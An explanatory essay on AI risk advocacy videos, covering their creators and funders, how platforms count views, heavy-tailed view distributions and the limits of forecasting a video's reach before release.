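# How predictable is the reach of AI risk videos?

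## AI risk videos, their funders and how reach is counted

AI risk videos are online videos that warn the public about dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. Nonprofits and private donors fund many of them, and usually have to commit the money before anyone knows whether a video will get ten thousand views or ten million. It is unclear how well funders can predict the number of views.

The worry behind most of these videos is loss of control: companies may build systems much more capable than people, the systems may pursue goals that nobody intended, and the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. Many of the videos don't go that far. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, reports that some sponsored videos cover how fast AI is improving or odd behaviour in existing systems, and that some of the sponsored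 creators mostly post about other subjects. Any count of "AI risk videos" therefore depends somewhat on how the person counting defines the category.

### Who makes the videos

Independent channels came first, each run by one person or a small team posting about little besides AI risk. Robert Miles is the original example, and Mox, a co-working and events space in San Francisco, credits his videos with inspiring dozens of career changes. Drew Spartz's newer channel, Species, aims at a broader public and had more than 300,000 subscribers by April 2026. Spartz has lately moved from industry news to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over.

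Funded studios work more like small production companies. Rational Animations makes animated explainers and employs its own writers. AI in Context, which belongs to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes overviews of AI for a general audience. A studio has to pay salaries whether or not its last video did well, so its funders are in effect paying for a series of videos.

A third group consists of general science channels, which sometimes take payment for a single video on AI and then return to their usual material. SciShow, the channel of the author and YouTuber Hank Green, made one such video. Advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers.

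Other creators post short clips on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube Shorts. Catherine Goetze gives tips on using AI under the handle @askcatgpt. Janet Oganah, who posts as JatGPT, talks about AI mainly in relation to work. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. Short-form creators appeal to funders largely because their viewers might never come across a channel devoted to AI risk.

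### Who pays, and how

The simplest arrangement is sponsorship. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, pays established creators to make videos on the subject. Figures from The Philadelphia Inquirer show why. Everything on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The difference mostly reflects the creator's existing audience, so it doesn't show whether ControlAI's message was more appealing in one place than in the other.

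A sponsor may also help shape the script. In *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, Rational Animations says that one of its writers, Arthur Frost, worked with ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, to adapt the main points of an online text called *The Compendium*, and that ControlAI gave several rounds of comments on the script. The video ends by asking viewers to support ControlAI. One reader of the announcement on the forum LessWrong liked the video but thought this ending would date it, and might betray viewers' trust if the organisation later disappointed them. Another reader accepted that a general "what to do" section would have lasted better, but wondered whether the real objection was to ControlAI itself. The first reader has a point about reach, since people can keep finding a video long after the campaign that paid for it has changed focus.

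Grants leave the creator with more freedom. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, runs a grant scheme called the *Digital Media Accelerator*. The scheme supports people who already have a following or an idea for reaching new audiences, and the institute especially favors creators who will cover AI risk regularly. Its examples of fundable work include a YouTube explainer series, a daily TikTok news account, a newsletter and a podcast. Recipients must disclose the support. By April 2026 the scheme had funded 30 projects, and its application form listed planned spending of $100,000 a month. In September 2026 the institute began prioritizing three topics: the industry's race to replace people, harms and incidents from advanced systems, and loss of control.

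Some creators ask donors directly for money through Manifund, a website where people post projects for funding. In Manifund's *Videos covering AI news and politics*, a former communications director of the campaign group PauseAI asked for a year's salary. The applicant hoped to grow from hundreds of thousands of monthly views to millions, but admitted that "predicting growth on social media is difficult". Another applicant, in Manifund's *Gen-Z-focused multimedia project that will raise awareness of AI safety and x-risk*, planned to buy some of the project's reach, budgeting $5,000 for paid collaborations and other distribution, the same amount as for cameras and microphones.

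Fellowships fund people at an earlier stage. Mox planned for twenty creators to spend three paid months working together in person. The programme that ran from January to March 2026, the Frame Fellowship, was smaller. Its 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, spent eight weeks in San Francisco with studio space, funding and advice from established AI risk creators. At least 60% of what they published in that time had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

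One of Frame's founders reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the cohort made more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views. That is about 27,000 views per piece, though a few pieces could account for most of the total while many were hardly seen. About 60% of the fellows later received money or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and other organisations, so the fellowship also screens communicators for later funders. The founder's first lesson was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes" by making more videos, running more experiments and getting feedback faster. This is reasonable for anyone who can't predict which videos will succeed. Frame scheduled a second cohort for August to November 2026.

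Funders can know much more about a video's reach in advance under some of these arrangements than others. A sponsor can look up how many views SciShow's last fifty episodes got before paying for a new one. One of Frame's fellows had about 6,000 followers, and a creator at that stage has very little track record to check.

Paying for this kind of advocacy has drawn criticism. On 5 September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about an offer she had turned down. According to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article on who is producing public anxiety about AI, a lobbying agency that would not name its client had offered her a high fee and a finished script saying that AI was about to destroy humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, had already blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex"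 of wealthy donors.

Creators who take the money tend to answer that they are informing people. Green said in April 2026 that he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views on AI, and that he leaned towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill us. The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) replied to Hossenfelder more directly in *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”*, comparing the grants with the foundation money behind children's educational television. The blogger argued that the pitch would have been normal for a channel that teaches, but was a bad fit for one whose audience wants independent judgement. The blogger conceded that it isn't always obvious which kind a YouTube channel is, which seems a good reason to insist on disclosure. The AI industry's side also buys influence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026)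 traced more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote largely pro-industry articles, mostly without saying so.

### What counts as a view

Reach can mean the number of times a video is viewed or the number of people who see it. Public counters show only views, and each platform decides what counts as a view.

An ordinary long YouTube video gains a view when a person clicks or taps the thumbnail and starts to watch. Shorts, which are clips of up to three minutes, play one after another as the user swipes, so nobody has to choose them. Until March 2025, a Short had to play for a minimum number of seconds before YouTube counted a view, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes Shorts View Counts, No Change To Monetization*. Since 31 March 2025, under the rule in YouTube's help pages, every start and replay counts, so a person who swipes a clip away at once adds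 a view, and a person who lets it loop three times adds three.

YouTube still shows creators the older measure in their private statistics, under the name "engaged views", but the public sees the larger number. A Short's public count from 2026 is therefore not comparable with one from 2024, and a creator whose public counts doubled over that period may not have doubled their reach.

YouTube has more recently made a similar change for long videos. It now counts a view from the first frame, and an engaged view if the video keeps playing for "some amount of seconds" after that. A click or tap still counts as both, so the two counts differ when a video starts playing without one. Search Engine Journal expected public view counts to rise as a result. The recommendation system has not changed, and most of the statistics that creators use are still based on engaged views. A funder comparing videos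 from before and after either change would do better to ask the creator for engaged views than to use the public view count.

### From views to viewer-minutes

Three other measures often stand in for reach, and they can move quite separately from views.

Unique viewers are the different people who watched during a given period. One person who watches a video three times counts as one unique viewer and three views. YouTube estimates the number of unique viewers and shows it to the channel's owner.

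Subscribers are accounts that have chosen to follow a channel. Their total builds up over years and counts followers of the whole channel. Many subscribers skip any given video, and a video that spreads widely mostly reaches people who never subscribed.

Watch time is the total time that everybody spent watching. The unit used from here on is the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one viewer, and sixty of them make a watch hour. The calculation is short:

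viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × average share watched

Take two invented videos, each with half a million views.

| | Long video | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Length | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Average share watched | 50% | 60% |
| Average time per view | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Viewer-minutes | 6,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Watch hours | 100,000 | 10,000 |

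The two videos have the same view count, and viewers of the Short watched a larger share of it, but the long video received ten times as much watch time.

Viewer-minutes also change less when a platform changes how it counts views. If YouTube starts to count people who swipe past after half a second, views jump but total watch time barely moves, because those people were hardly watching. The formula's weak point is its last term, the average share watched, which only the creator can see. Outsiders can look up a video's views and length, but they often have to guess the share. Guessing 50% when the true share is 30% inflates the result by two thirds.

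Watching time still leaves out who was watching and what they took away. A quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM) multiplies each viewer-minute by judgements of how valuable the audience and the message are. These judgements are subjective, and two careful people can disagree widely about them.

### How AI risk compares with other AI videos

Most of what people watch about AI is unrelated to catastrophe. The best evidence is *Memes > Doom* (2026), an analysis of roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 that matched keywords for positive or negative feeling about AI. The researchers transcribed the videos, which had more than 2 billion views in total, and used two language models to sort them by stance and then by topic. They set the thresholds for sorting using samples that people had checked by hand, and weighted each topic by views and plays.

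Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos that resisted it by about 3 to 1. Among the resisting videos, the largest topic was the theft of creative work, at 22%, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19%. Job losses and general dislike of AI made up 13% each, existential risk 8%, and energy and data centres 6%. Many of the most popular videos on existential risk simply showed well-known figures, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, giving their opinions.

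If the 3-to-1 ratio holds for views as well as for numbers of videos, existential risk accounts for about 2% of the total, or roughly 40 million views. This estimate would be too high if the 2 billion views include videos that the researchers later filtered out as irrelevant. It may also be too low, because keyword searches can miss videos with sober titles, and a video about AI and jobs may discuss AI risk without using the term.

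The comparison also depends on what counts as embracing AI. Memes and visual effects made up 43% of the videos counted that way, and one reader objected that these show people using AI but are little evidence of what anyone thinks of it. Without them, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1, and the share for existential risk rises to about 3%. That category is so small on either count that a single video with ten million views would equal a quarter of its 40 million.

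## How unequal online attention is

A category in which one video can account for a quarter of all views is fairly normal for YouTube. Views there have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large values are rare but make up much of the total. Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. Unlike average height, which describes most people fairly well, the average view count describes very few videos, so a funder who plans around it can be badly wrong.

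### Measured views and subscribers

YouTube doesn't publish the view count of its typical video, and its search and recommendation pages mostly show popular ones. Every video has an 11-character identifier in its web address, so researchers have used programs to try random identifiers and keep the ones that exist. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew the first such sample in *Dialing for Videos*, using data they collected in 2022. Finding 10,016 videos took about 18 trillion attempts, according to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*.

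The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that the sixteen most popular videos in the sample had more than half of all views. Only 13% of the videos sampled had more than 1,000 views, and 4.9% had none. RedShark News put the "average" at 41 views, which is presumably the median, because the mean must be above 130 if 13% of the videos had more than 1,000 views each.

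A faster method soon allowed larger samples. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, collected 246,381 random videos between September 2023 and March 2024, then used speech-recognition software to identify those in four languages. The 33,772 videos that were clearly in English had a median of 38 views and a mean of 7,644. The top 1% of these videos received 85% of the views, and the top 0.1%, about 34 videos, received 54%. Spanish, Hindi and Russian videos had similar medians, between 34 and 39, but their means were all above 10,000.

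Many videos in the random samples, such as homework assignments, recorded Zoom meetings and three-second clips, were never meant for a wide audience, so getting more views than they do isn't much of an achievement for a professional explainer about AI. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard on which a video with 150 views is in the 68th percentile. Channels with at least 250,000 subscribers are closer to what sponsors pay for. In January 2019, their new videos averaged about 58,000 views in the first week (Pew Research Center, 2019).

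Older data leave out more of the obscure videos and still show great inequality. Brouwer (2015) reported that about 5% of YouTube's videos, those with at least 10,000 views, had about 95% of all views. In *The Long Tail of Web Video*, Rossetto and Schuldt analysed about 100 million videos crawled in 2016 and found that the top 1% had 54% of the views. In their data, the genres closest to AI risk had mean view counts 10 to 18 times the median. Science and technology videos had a mean of about 36,000 views and a median of 3,400, compared with 13,200 and 976 for nonprofits and activism, and 33,000 and 1,900 for education.

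Subscriber counts vary widely too. For *TUBE-CENSUS*, Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026) used the Internet Archive's copies of YouTube pages to list more than 106 million channels, with subscriber counts from 2006 to 2023. They sorted English-language channels with at least 20 archived copies into 50 topics. The median channel for nursery rhymes and toys had 359,000 subscribers, the median mathematics channel had about 67,000, and the median channel in the largest gaming topic had about 7,100. The median channel for people running for office had 53. These medians are probably higher than those for all channels on the same topics, because the Internet Archive copies popular channels more often. The paper doesn't give the share of subscribers that the top 1% of channels hold, so its figures can't be compared directly with the ones for views.

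### Two distributions with heavy tails

The usual candidates for data like these are the lognormal distribution and the power law. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. Its density, which measures how common outcomes near x are, is

p(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of ln x. The median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, whatever the median is. With σ = 2, the mean is about 7.4 times the median.

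Lognormals arise when many independent factors multiply. A video's views depend on how many people YouTube shows it to, what share of them click, what share of those pass it on, and so on. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve as long as no single term dominates. Suppose ten independent factors each either double a video's views or halve them. Each factor moves the natural logarithm of the views up or down by 0.69, so σ is 0.69 × √10, or about 2.2. One video in 1,024 gets all ten doublings, which gives it 1,024 times the median views.

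A power law has the density

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−α), for x of at least x_min

where x_min is the smallest value that the law covers and α is the density exponent. The chance of exceeding x is (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1)), so its exponent is one lower. Some papers quote that lower number, and a reader can easily mistake an exponent of 1.1 for a different result from one of 2.1. All the exponents below are density exponents.

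Cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success, can produce a power law. In a simple model, views arrive one at a time. One in ten goes to a new video, and the rest go to existing videos in proportion to the views they already have. A video that appeared when the platform had s total views has about (t/s)^0.9 views by the time the total is t. To have at least k views by then, it must have appeared before the total reached t × k^(−1/0.9). New videos appear at a steady rate, so the share of videos with at least k views is k^(−1.11), a power law with a density exponent of about 2.1.

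In this model, the biggest videos are the oldest, which fits YouTube poorly. Rossetto and Schuldt found that videos seemed to collect most of their views in the first few days, and that view counts hardly depended on age among videos up to about four years old. They had only one count per video, so they couldn't track views over time. Cumulative advantage could still affect views within those first days, and experiments have tested it more directly.

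The two processes are also more similar than they look. Lecture slides from the University of Ioannina describe an income that doubles with probability one third and halves with probability two thirds at every step. After many steps, incomes are lognormal. If a floor stops them from falling below the starting level, the same process produces a power law instead. Each income level above the floor is double the one before and has half as many people, so the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x and the density exponent is 2. Because adding a floor changes the shape of the distribution even at the top, that shape is weak evidence about what caused it.

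Neither process limits how large an audience can grow, but real audiences are finite. Eggleston and colleagues found that many leading channels gained subscribers slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. They suggest that a channel may eventually run out of new people interested in its subject.

### Telling the two apart

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola. When σ is large, the parabola bends so gently that a long stretch of it looks straight. Around any value x, a lognormal has the same slope as a power law with exponent 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ². With σ = 2, that exponent is 2.15 at 100 times the median and 2.7 at 1,000 times the median. Someone with data only from around 100 times the median could easily report a power law with an exponent a little above 2.

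Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a stricter test with three steps:

1. Fit the power law. For a given x_min, the best estimate of α is 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), where the sum runs over the n values above x_min. The researcher picks the x_min that brings the fitted curve closest to the data.
2. Check whether the fit is plausible. A computer generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law and fits each one afresh. If no more than 10% of them lie further from their own fits than the real data do, the researcher rejects the power law.
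3. Compare it with the alternatives. The researcher calculates how probable the data are under the power law and under, say, a lognormal, and then checks whether the difference is too large to be chance.

They tried this on 24 datasets that people had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the second step. But the third step ruled out the lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of files sent over the web, which had already failed as a power law. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* fitted a power law clearly better than every alternative. Sales of bestselling books fitted the power law and the lognormal about equally well. The number of visits that websites got from America Online customers in one day did not fit a power law, and fitted a lognormal much better.

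With 100 values or fewer, the second step usually couldn't reject a power law even when Clauset and colleagues had generated the data from a lognormal. A funder with fifty videos therefore can't expect to determine from its own results whether their reach follows a power law.

The large YouTube samples allow a rougher check, because each distribution implies a share of views for the top videos. Under a power law, the top fraction q of videos gets q^((α − 2)/(α − 1)) of all views. Under a lognormal, it gets Φ(σ − z), where Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve below y, and z is the point with a fraction q of the curve above it.

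| Share of all views held by the | Top 0.1% | Top 1% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English videos, 2023–24 | 54% | 85% | 98% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3.26 | 57% | 82% | 98% |
| Crawled videos, 2016 | 27% | 54% | 88% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.45 | 26% | 55% | 88% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 14% | 37% | 76% |
| Power law, α = 2.1 | 53% | 66% | 81% |

The value of 3.26 comes only from the ratio of the English mean to the English median, so its close match with the shares supports a lognormal. The match for 2.45 is weaker evidence, because that value was chosen to fit the shares. No single power law fits either set of videos across its whole range. With an exponent of 2.1, for example, the top 0.1% would hold about the right share of English views, but the top 10% would hold far too little.

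Even among the most popular videos, the 2016 YouTube data favour a lognormal over a power law. Under a power law, the exponent would stay the same however far up the ranking the calculation starts, whereas under a lognormal it would rise. In the data it rises from about 2.3 when comparing the top 10% with the top 1%, to about 2.45 when comparing the top 1% with the top 0.1%. Rossetto and Schuldt also report that the top 0.007% held 10% of views, which raises the exponent to about 2.6. A full test would need the individual view counts.

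Facebook data look more like a power law. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) measured cascades, the chains of reshares that start from one post. It counted reshares over 28 days for public photos from June 2013, excluding photos with fewer than five. The exponent was 2.2 for photos from individual users and 2.1 for photos from pages, which are the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public bodies. The fit for pages covers only cascades of at least 2,000 reshares, while the fit for individuals starts at 10. The study also counted reshares rather than views, so an exponent of 2.1 is better treated as a plausible bad case for video than as a measurement.

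### What one hit does to an average

If a funder's videos have a median of 10,000 views and follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the mean is about 74,000 views, and only 16% of videos reach it. That distribution is slightly less unequal than the genres above, where the gap between mean and median implies a σ of 2.2 to 2.4. If views instead follow a power law with an exponent of 2.1 and the same median, the mean is about 59,000, and only 7% of videos reach it.

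Most of the difference between the median and the mean comes from videos that a small programme will probably never have. A batch of ten has a 90% chance of containing no video from the top 1%, and a batch of fifty has a 61% chance. The table gives the expected average for batches with and without a top-1% video.

| | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Power law, α = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median video | 10,000 | 10,000 |
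| True mean | 74,000 | 59,000 |
| Average of a batch with no top-1% video | 47,000 | 20,000 |
| Average size of a top-1% video | 2.7 million | 3.9 million |
| Average of ten videos, one from the top 1% | 317,000 | 404,000 |
| Average of fifty videos, one from the top 1% | 101,000 | 97,000 |

If the tenth video is the hit, the programme's average rises almost sevenfold under the lognormal and twentyfold under the power law. With fifty videos, one hit still doubles the average under the lognormal and multiplies it by nearly five under the power law, even though the other 49 videos are no better than before. An evaluator would have understated the programme's long-run average a month before the hit and overstated it a month after.

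Even among hits, view counts are hard to predict. Under the power law, half of the videos in the top 1% have fewer than about 660,000 views, but a few very popular ones raise the group's average to 3.9 million.

With more videos, average reach becomes more predictable, but slowly. The standard deviation of this lognormal is 7.3 times its mean, so the standard error of an average over fifty videos is about as large as the mean. Reducing that error to 10% of the mean would take more than 5,000 videos.

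The power law has a finite mean but infinite variance because α is between 2 and 3, so there is no standard error to calculate. The typical error of an average shrinks as n^(−1/11), where n is the number of videos, so halving it takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as many videos. Actual view counts can't have infinite variance, since there are only so many people to watch. But within the range where the power law holds, the spread that a funder calculates from past results tends to keep growing as bigger hits arrive.

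The median varies much less between samples than the mean does. In a batch of fifty videos drawn from the lognormal, the sample median falls within a factor of about 1.4 of the true median roughly two times in three, and for the power law it is more accurate still. McGrady and colleagues' samples show the same contrast. The four medians differ by only five views, while the mean is 7,644 for English and 10,883 for Spanish. With a σ of 3.26, even an average over 33,772 videos has a standard error about as large as the mean, so a handful of videos could explain the gap between the two means.

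### When the choice of distribution matters

Under either distribution, most videos get far fewer views than the mean, a few get a large share of all views, and averages over ten or fifty videos are unreliable. A funder can act on this without knowing which distribution is right. It makes sense to report the median alongside the mean and to judge forecasts by ratios, so that predicting 10,000 views for a video that gets 20,000 counts as large an error as predicting 100,000 for one that gets 200,000.

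The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters when estimating the value of hits larger than any in the data. In the example above, the 99th percentile is about 8.1 times the 90th under both distributions, so they look the same over that range. But a one-in-10,000 video gets about 17 million views under the lognormal and 23 million under the power law, and for a one-in-a-million video the figures are 135 million and 1.5 billion. Clauset and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation because two curves that fit the observed data equally well can give very different estimates for rare events.

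Whether views follow a power law or a lognormal also affects what to expect from a video that is already doing well. Under a power law with an exponent of 2.1, half of the videos that pass any given size go on to reach at least 1.9 times that size, whether they have just passed ten thousand views or ten million. Cheng and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their data, where about half of the cascades that reached a given size went on to double it. Under the lognormal, the multiple shrinks as videos get larger. Half of the videos that pass the 90th percentile reach at least 2.1 times that size, but for videos that pass the size only one in 10,000 reach, the multiple is only 1.4.

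Even if a power law is the right model, its exponent is uncertain. Raising the exponent from 2.1 to 2.2 cuts the top 1%'s share from 66% to 46% and the mean from 11 times x_min to 6 times. By the formula that Clauset and colleagues give, the standard error of an exponent estimated from fifty videos is about 0.16. Fifty videos are therefore too few to distinguish 2.1 from 2.2, or even to rule out an exponent below 2, where the mean is infinite. I would not trust any estimate of a programme's expected reach that depends on the exponent's first decimal place.

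For most funders, how widely views vary probably matters more than which formula best describes the most-viewed videos. Figures for all of YouTube combine enormous channels with people who post for their families, but a funder usually knows which channel a video will appear on. If knowing the channel reduced the spread, σ, from 2 to 1, the mean would fall from 7.4 times the median to 1.6 times, and the top 1% of videos would get 9% of the views instead of 37%.

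## How far a creator's audience predicts reach before release

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so cutting σ from 2 to 1 would reduce the variance in log views from 4 to 1. Knowing the channel would therefore have to account for three quarters of the variance. Several research teams have measured how much of this kind of variation can be forecast before release. In the largest study, which used Twitter data, the size of a creator's audience improved forecasts somewhat and the creator's past results improved them much more, but over half of the variation remained unexplained.

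### What R² measures

The usual score for such forecasts is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − average)²

The sum in the denominator is the squared error of a forecaster who predicts the overall average every time. R² is 0 for a forecaster who does only as well as that, negative for one who does worse, and 1 for a perfect one. An R² of 0.5 means the squared error is half that of always predicting the average, which makes the typical error only 29% smaller.

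The score also depends on whether the forecaster works with raw views or their logarithms. Suppose 99 videos get 10,000 views each and one gets 10 million. If every forecast is half the actual figure, the error in raw views is 5,000 for each of the 99 videos and 5 million for the other, so that one video accounts for most of the total error. With logarithms, all 100 errors are the same size.

| Forecast for the 99 ordinary videos | Forecast for the hit | R² on raw views | R² on log views |
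|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (ten times too high) | 10 million (exactly right) | 0.99 | −10 |
| 10,000 (exactly right) | 1 million (ten times too low) | 0.18 | 0.89 |

On raw views, the first forecaster looks nearly perfect despite being badly wrong about 99 of 100 videos, because the one hit accounts for 99% of the variance. A high R² on raw counts mostly means that the forecasts for the largest items were accurate. On a log scale, every tenfold error counts the same, which suits a funder who judges forecasts by ratios. Converting one score into the other requires the individual results, so it matters which scale each study used.

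### Predicting a group, a ranking or one video

Calling popularity "predictable" can mean that people can predict the average of a group, the ranking of items within it, or the result of a single item. An invented example shows the difference. Half of a set of videos come from small channels, where a typical video gets 10,000 views, and half from larger channels, where a typical video gets 100,000. In each group, about two thirds of videos get between one fifth and five times the typical number of views.

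With 10,000 videos in each group, a forecaster can predict either group's typical view count next year to within a few percent, as long as nothing else changes. Ranking is harder, but a forecaster who takes one video from each group and guesses that the larger channel's video will get more views is right about 84% of the time. But for a single video from a small channel, the range that covers 90% of outcomes runs from about 700 to 140,000 views. The R² for single videos, on log views, is only 0.34.

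Figures for whole channels can greatly overstate how well audience size predicts a video's reach. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 between channels' subscriber counts and their total views. A channel's total adds up all its videos, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. Views also raise subscriber counts, since people often subscribe because they have already watched. The correlation gives a sponsor buying one video little information about how much views vary among a channel's videos.

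### Skill, luck and 852 million posts

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, treat success as skill plus luck, a distinction they take from the writer Michael Mauboussin. Their "skill" is very broad. It covers every stable quality of the work and its creator, and can include the context too. Luck is whatever randomness remains. The share of variation due to luck is then

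F = average variance among items of equal skill / total variance

F is 0 if items of equal skill all do equally well, and 1 if they vary as much as items in general. A forecaster who knew every item's skill exactly would have an R² of 1 − F, and more data could not raise it. Real forecasters know less, so the variance they fail to explain comes from both luck and their own ignorance.

To test how accurate a real forecast could be, Martin and colleagues collected Twitter posts from February 2015 that contained links. They removed spam and kept only posts linking to 100 popular English-language sites, including YouTube, which left 852 million posts by about 51 million users. They counted each post's retweets until the end of March. They trained models on the first three weeks of posts and tested them on the last week. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, gave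 the best results.

| What the model used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content: site, subject, topic, and how posts with the same link had done before | below 0.05 |
| Basic account data: followers, accounts followed, number of posts, age of account | about 0.2 |
| Account data plus the user's average retweets on up to 200 earlier posts | 0.42 to 0.48 |

The lower figure in the last row is for all the posts, and the higher one is for the 183 million with complete data. Adding content barely improved the last model. Past success alone predicted almost as much of the variation as everything combined, and more than twice as much as follower count and the other basic account data together.

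A creator's average views on past videos reflect the size of the audience, how many of those people still pay attention, and how often they share what they watch. A sponsor choosing between two channels should therefore give more weight to views on recent videos than to subscriber counts.

A small simulation supports the idea that an audience's willingness can matter more than its size. Ormerod and Evans (2010), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, built networks of 1,000 artificial people who each adopted something once a large enough share of their contacts had done so. The number of contacts the first adopters had hardly ever helped predict how far adoption spread, but how easily those contacts could be persuaded helped a great deal. The average R² was between 0.32 and 0.46, depending on the type of network, on a transformed scale similar to logs. Sponsors can't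 look up everyone's threshold for adopting, as a forecaster could in this simulation, but a creator's past results are a rough substitute.

The Twitter R² values appear to be on raw counts, because Martin and colleagues describe no log transformation of retweets and their simulations use the variance of cascade size itself. The values therefore mainly measure how well the models predicted the largest cascades. The models also predicted retweets rather than views. The poor result for content comes from fairly crude descriptions, such as a link's subject category and the words in its title, so it doesn't show that the quality of a video is unimportant.

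### How averages can be right when single forecasts are wrong

*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011), an earlier Twitter study, shows the gap between groups and individuals especially clearly. It followed 74 million chains of reposts that 1.6 million users started in autumn 2009, and used each user's record in the first month to predict the average size of that user's chains in the second. The model was a single decision tree, which sorts users into groups and predicts the group's average for everyone in it.

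The model's inputs were follower count, activity, account age and several measures of past success, but the tree used only follower count and the average number of reposts a user's past posts had received from direct followers. Its highest prediction, about 8.7 reposts per post, was for users with at least about 1,870 followers whose past posts had averaged more than 6.2 reposts from direct followers.

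The R² between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for group averages but 0.34 for individual users. Within a group, some users did far better than predicted and many did worse. Those errors cancel in the group's average but not in the comparison of individual users. Similarly, the forecaster in the invented example could predict each group's typical views but not those of one video. Bakshy and colleagues write that a large following and past success are probably necessary for a big cascade but far from sufficient.

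The 0.34 applies to the logarithm of a user's average over a month, not to single posts, and averaging removes some of the luck. For single posts, Bakshy and colleagues used 795 links that paid workers had rated for interest, positive feeling and other qualities, and the R² was 0.31. Links rated more interesting spread further on average, but the ratings did not improve the forecasts at all. The sample contained far more large cascades than a random one would, which probably raised the R².

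Bakshy and colleagues concluded that marketers should spread their money over many people and rely on average results. They also calculated which users were the best value, assuming that each sponsored post costs a cent per follower plus a fixed cost for finding and recruiting the person. With no fixed cost, the best value came from users with about 14 followers. With a fixed cost of $100, it still came from fairly ordinary users, and the most influential users became the best value only at around $1,000. Videos have much higher fixed costs than tweets because someone has to write, film and edit them, so the case for small creators is weaker for a funder who pays for production.

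### How well a perfect forecaster could do

An R² of 0.48 could mean that luck accounts for about half of the variation in outcomes, or that the models were missing something. To separate these explanations, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users where chance was the only unknown. Each item had a reproduction number, the average number of new people each sharer passes it to. They ran 8 billion cascades, repeating each combination of starting user and reproduction number 1,000 times, and measured how much the results varied between repeats.

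If all items were equally appealing, a forecaster who knew who had posted each one could reach an R² of about 0.93 at realistic reproduction numbers of 0.2 to 0.3, with luck accounting for the rest. When appeal varied between items by 15% around an average of 0.2, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each item's exact appeal.

Real differences in quality make success harder to predict because chance affects the reach of appealing items more. In a simpler chain, the number of people each sharer recruits follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent chance events). Raising the reproduction number from 0.2 to 0.8 then raises the average cascade from 1.25 people to 5, but the standard deviation rises sixteenfold, from about 0.6 to 10. A few appealing items therefore add a lot of unpredictable variation.

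Small errors in estimating appeal also lower the limit. With equally appealing items and a reproduction number of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the forecaster's typical error grew from 20% to 30%. Probably no one can judge an unreleased video's appeal that precisely.

These simulations show that luck alone could keep R² well below 1, but the exact limits don't carry over to YouTube. People in the simulations find things only through one another, whereas YouTube recommends videos to strangers. The limits are also for raw cascade sizes, and a few enormous cascades account for most of the variance in those. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that R² is sensitive to such outliers and that other measures could give different results.

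### Whether newer models do better

The older models may have done badly because they couldn't process the video or the meaning of its title. Martin and colleagues accepted that better data or methods might raise the models' scores, and models from 2025 and 2026 offer a way to test this.

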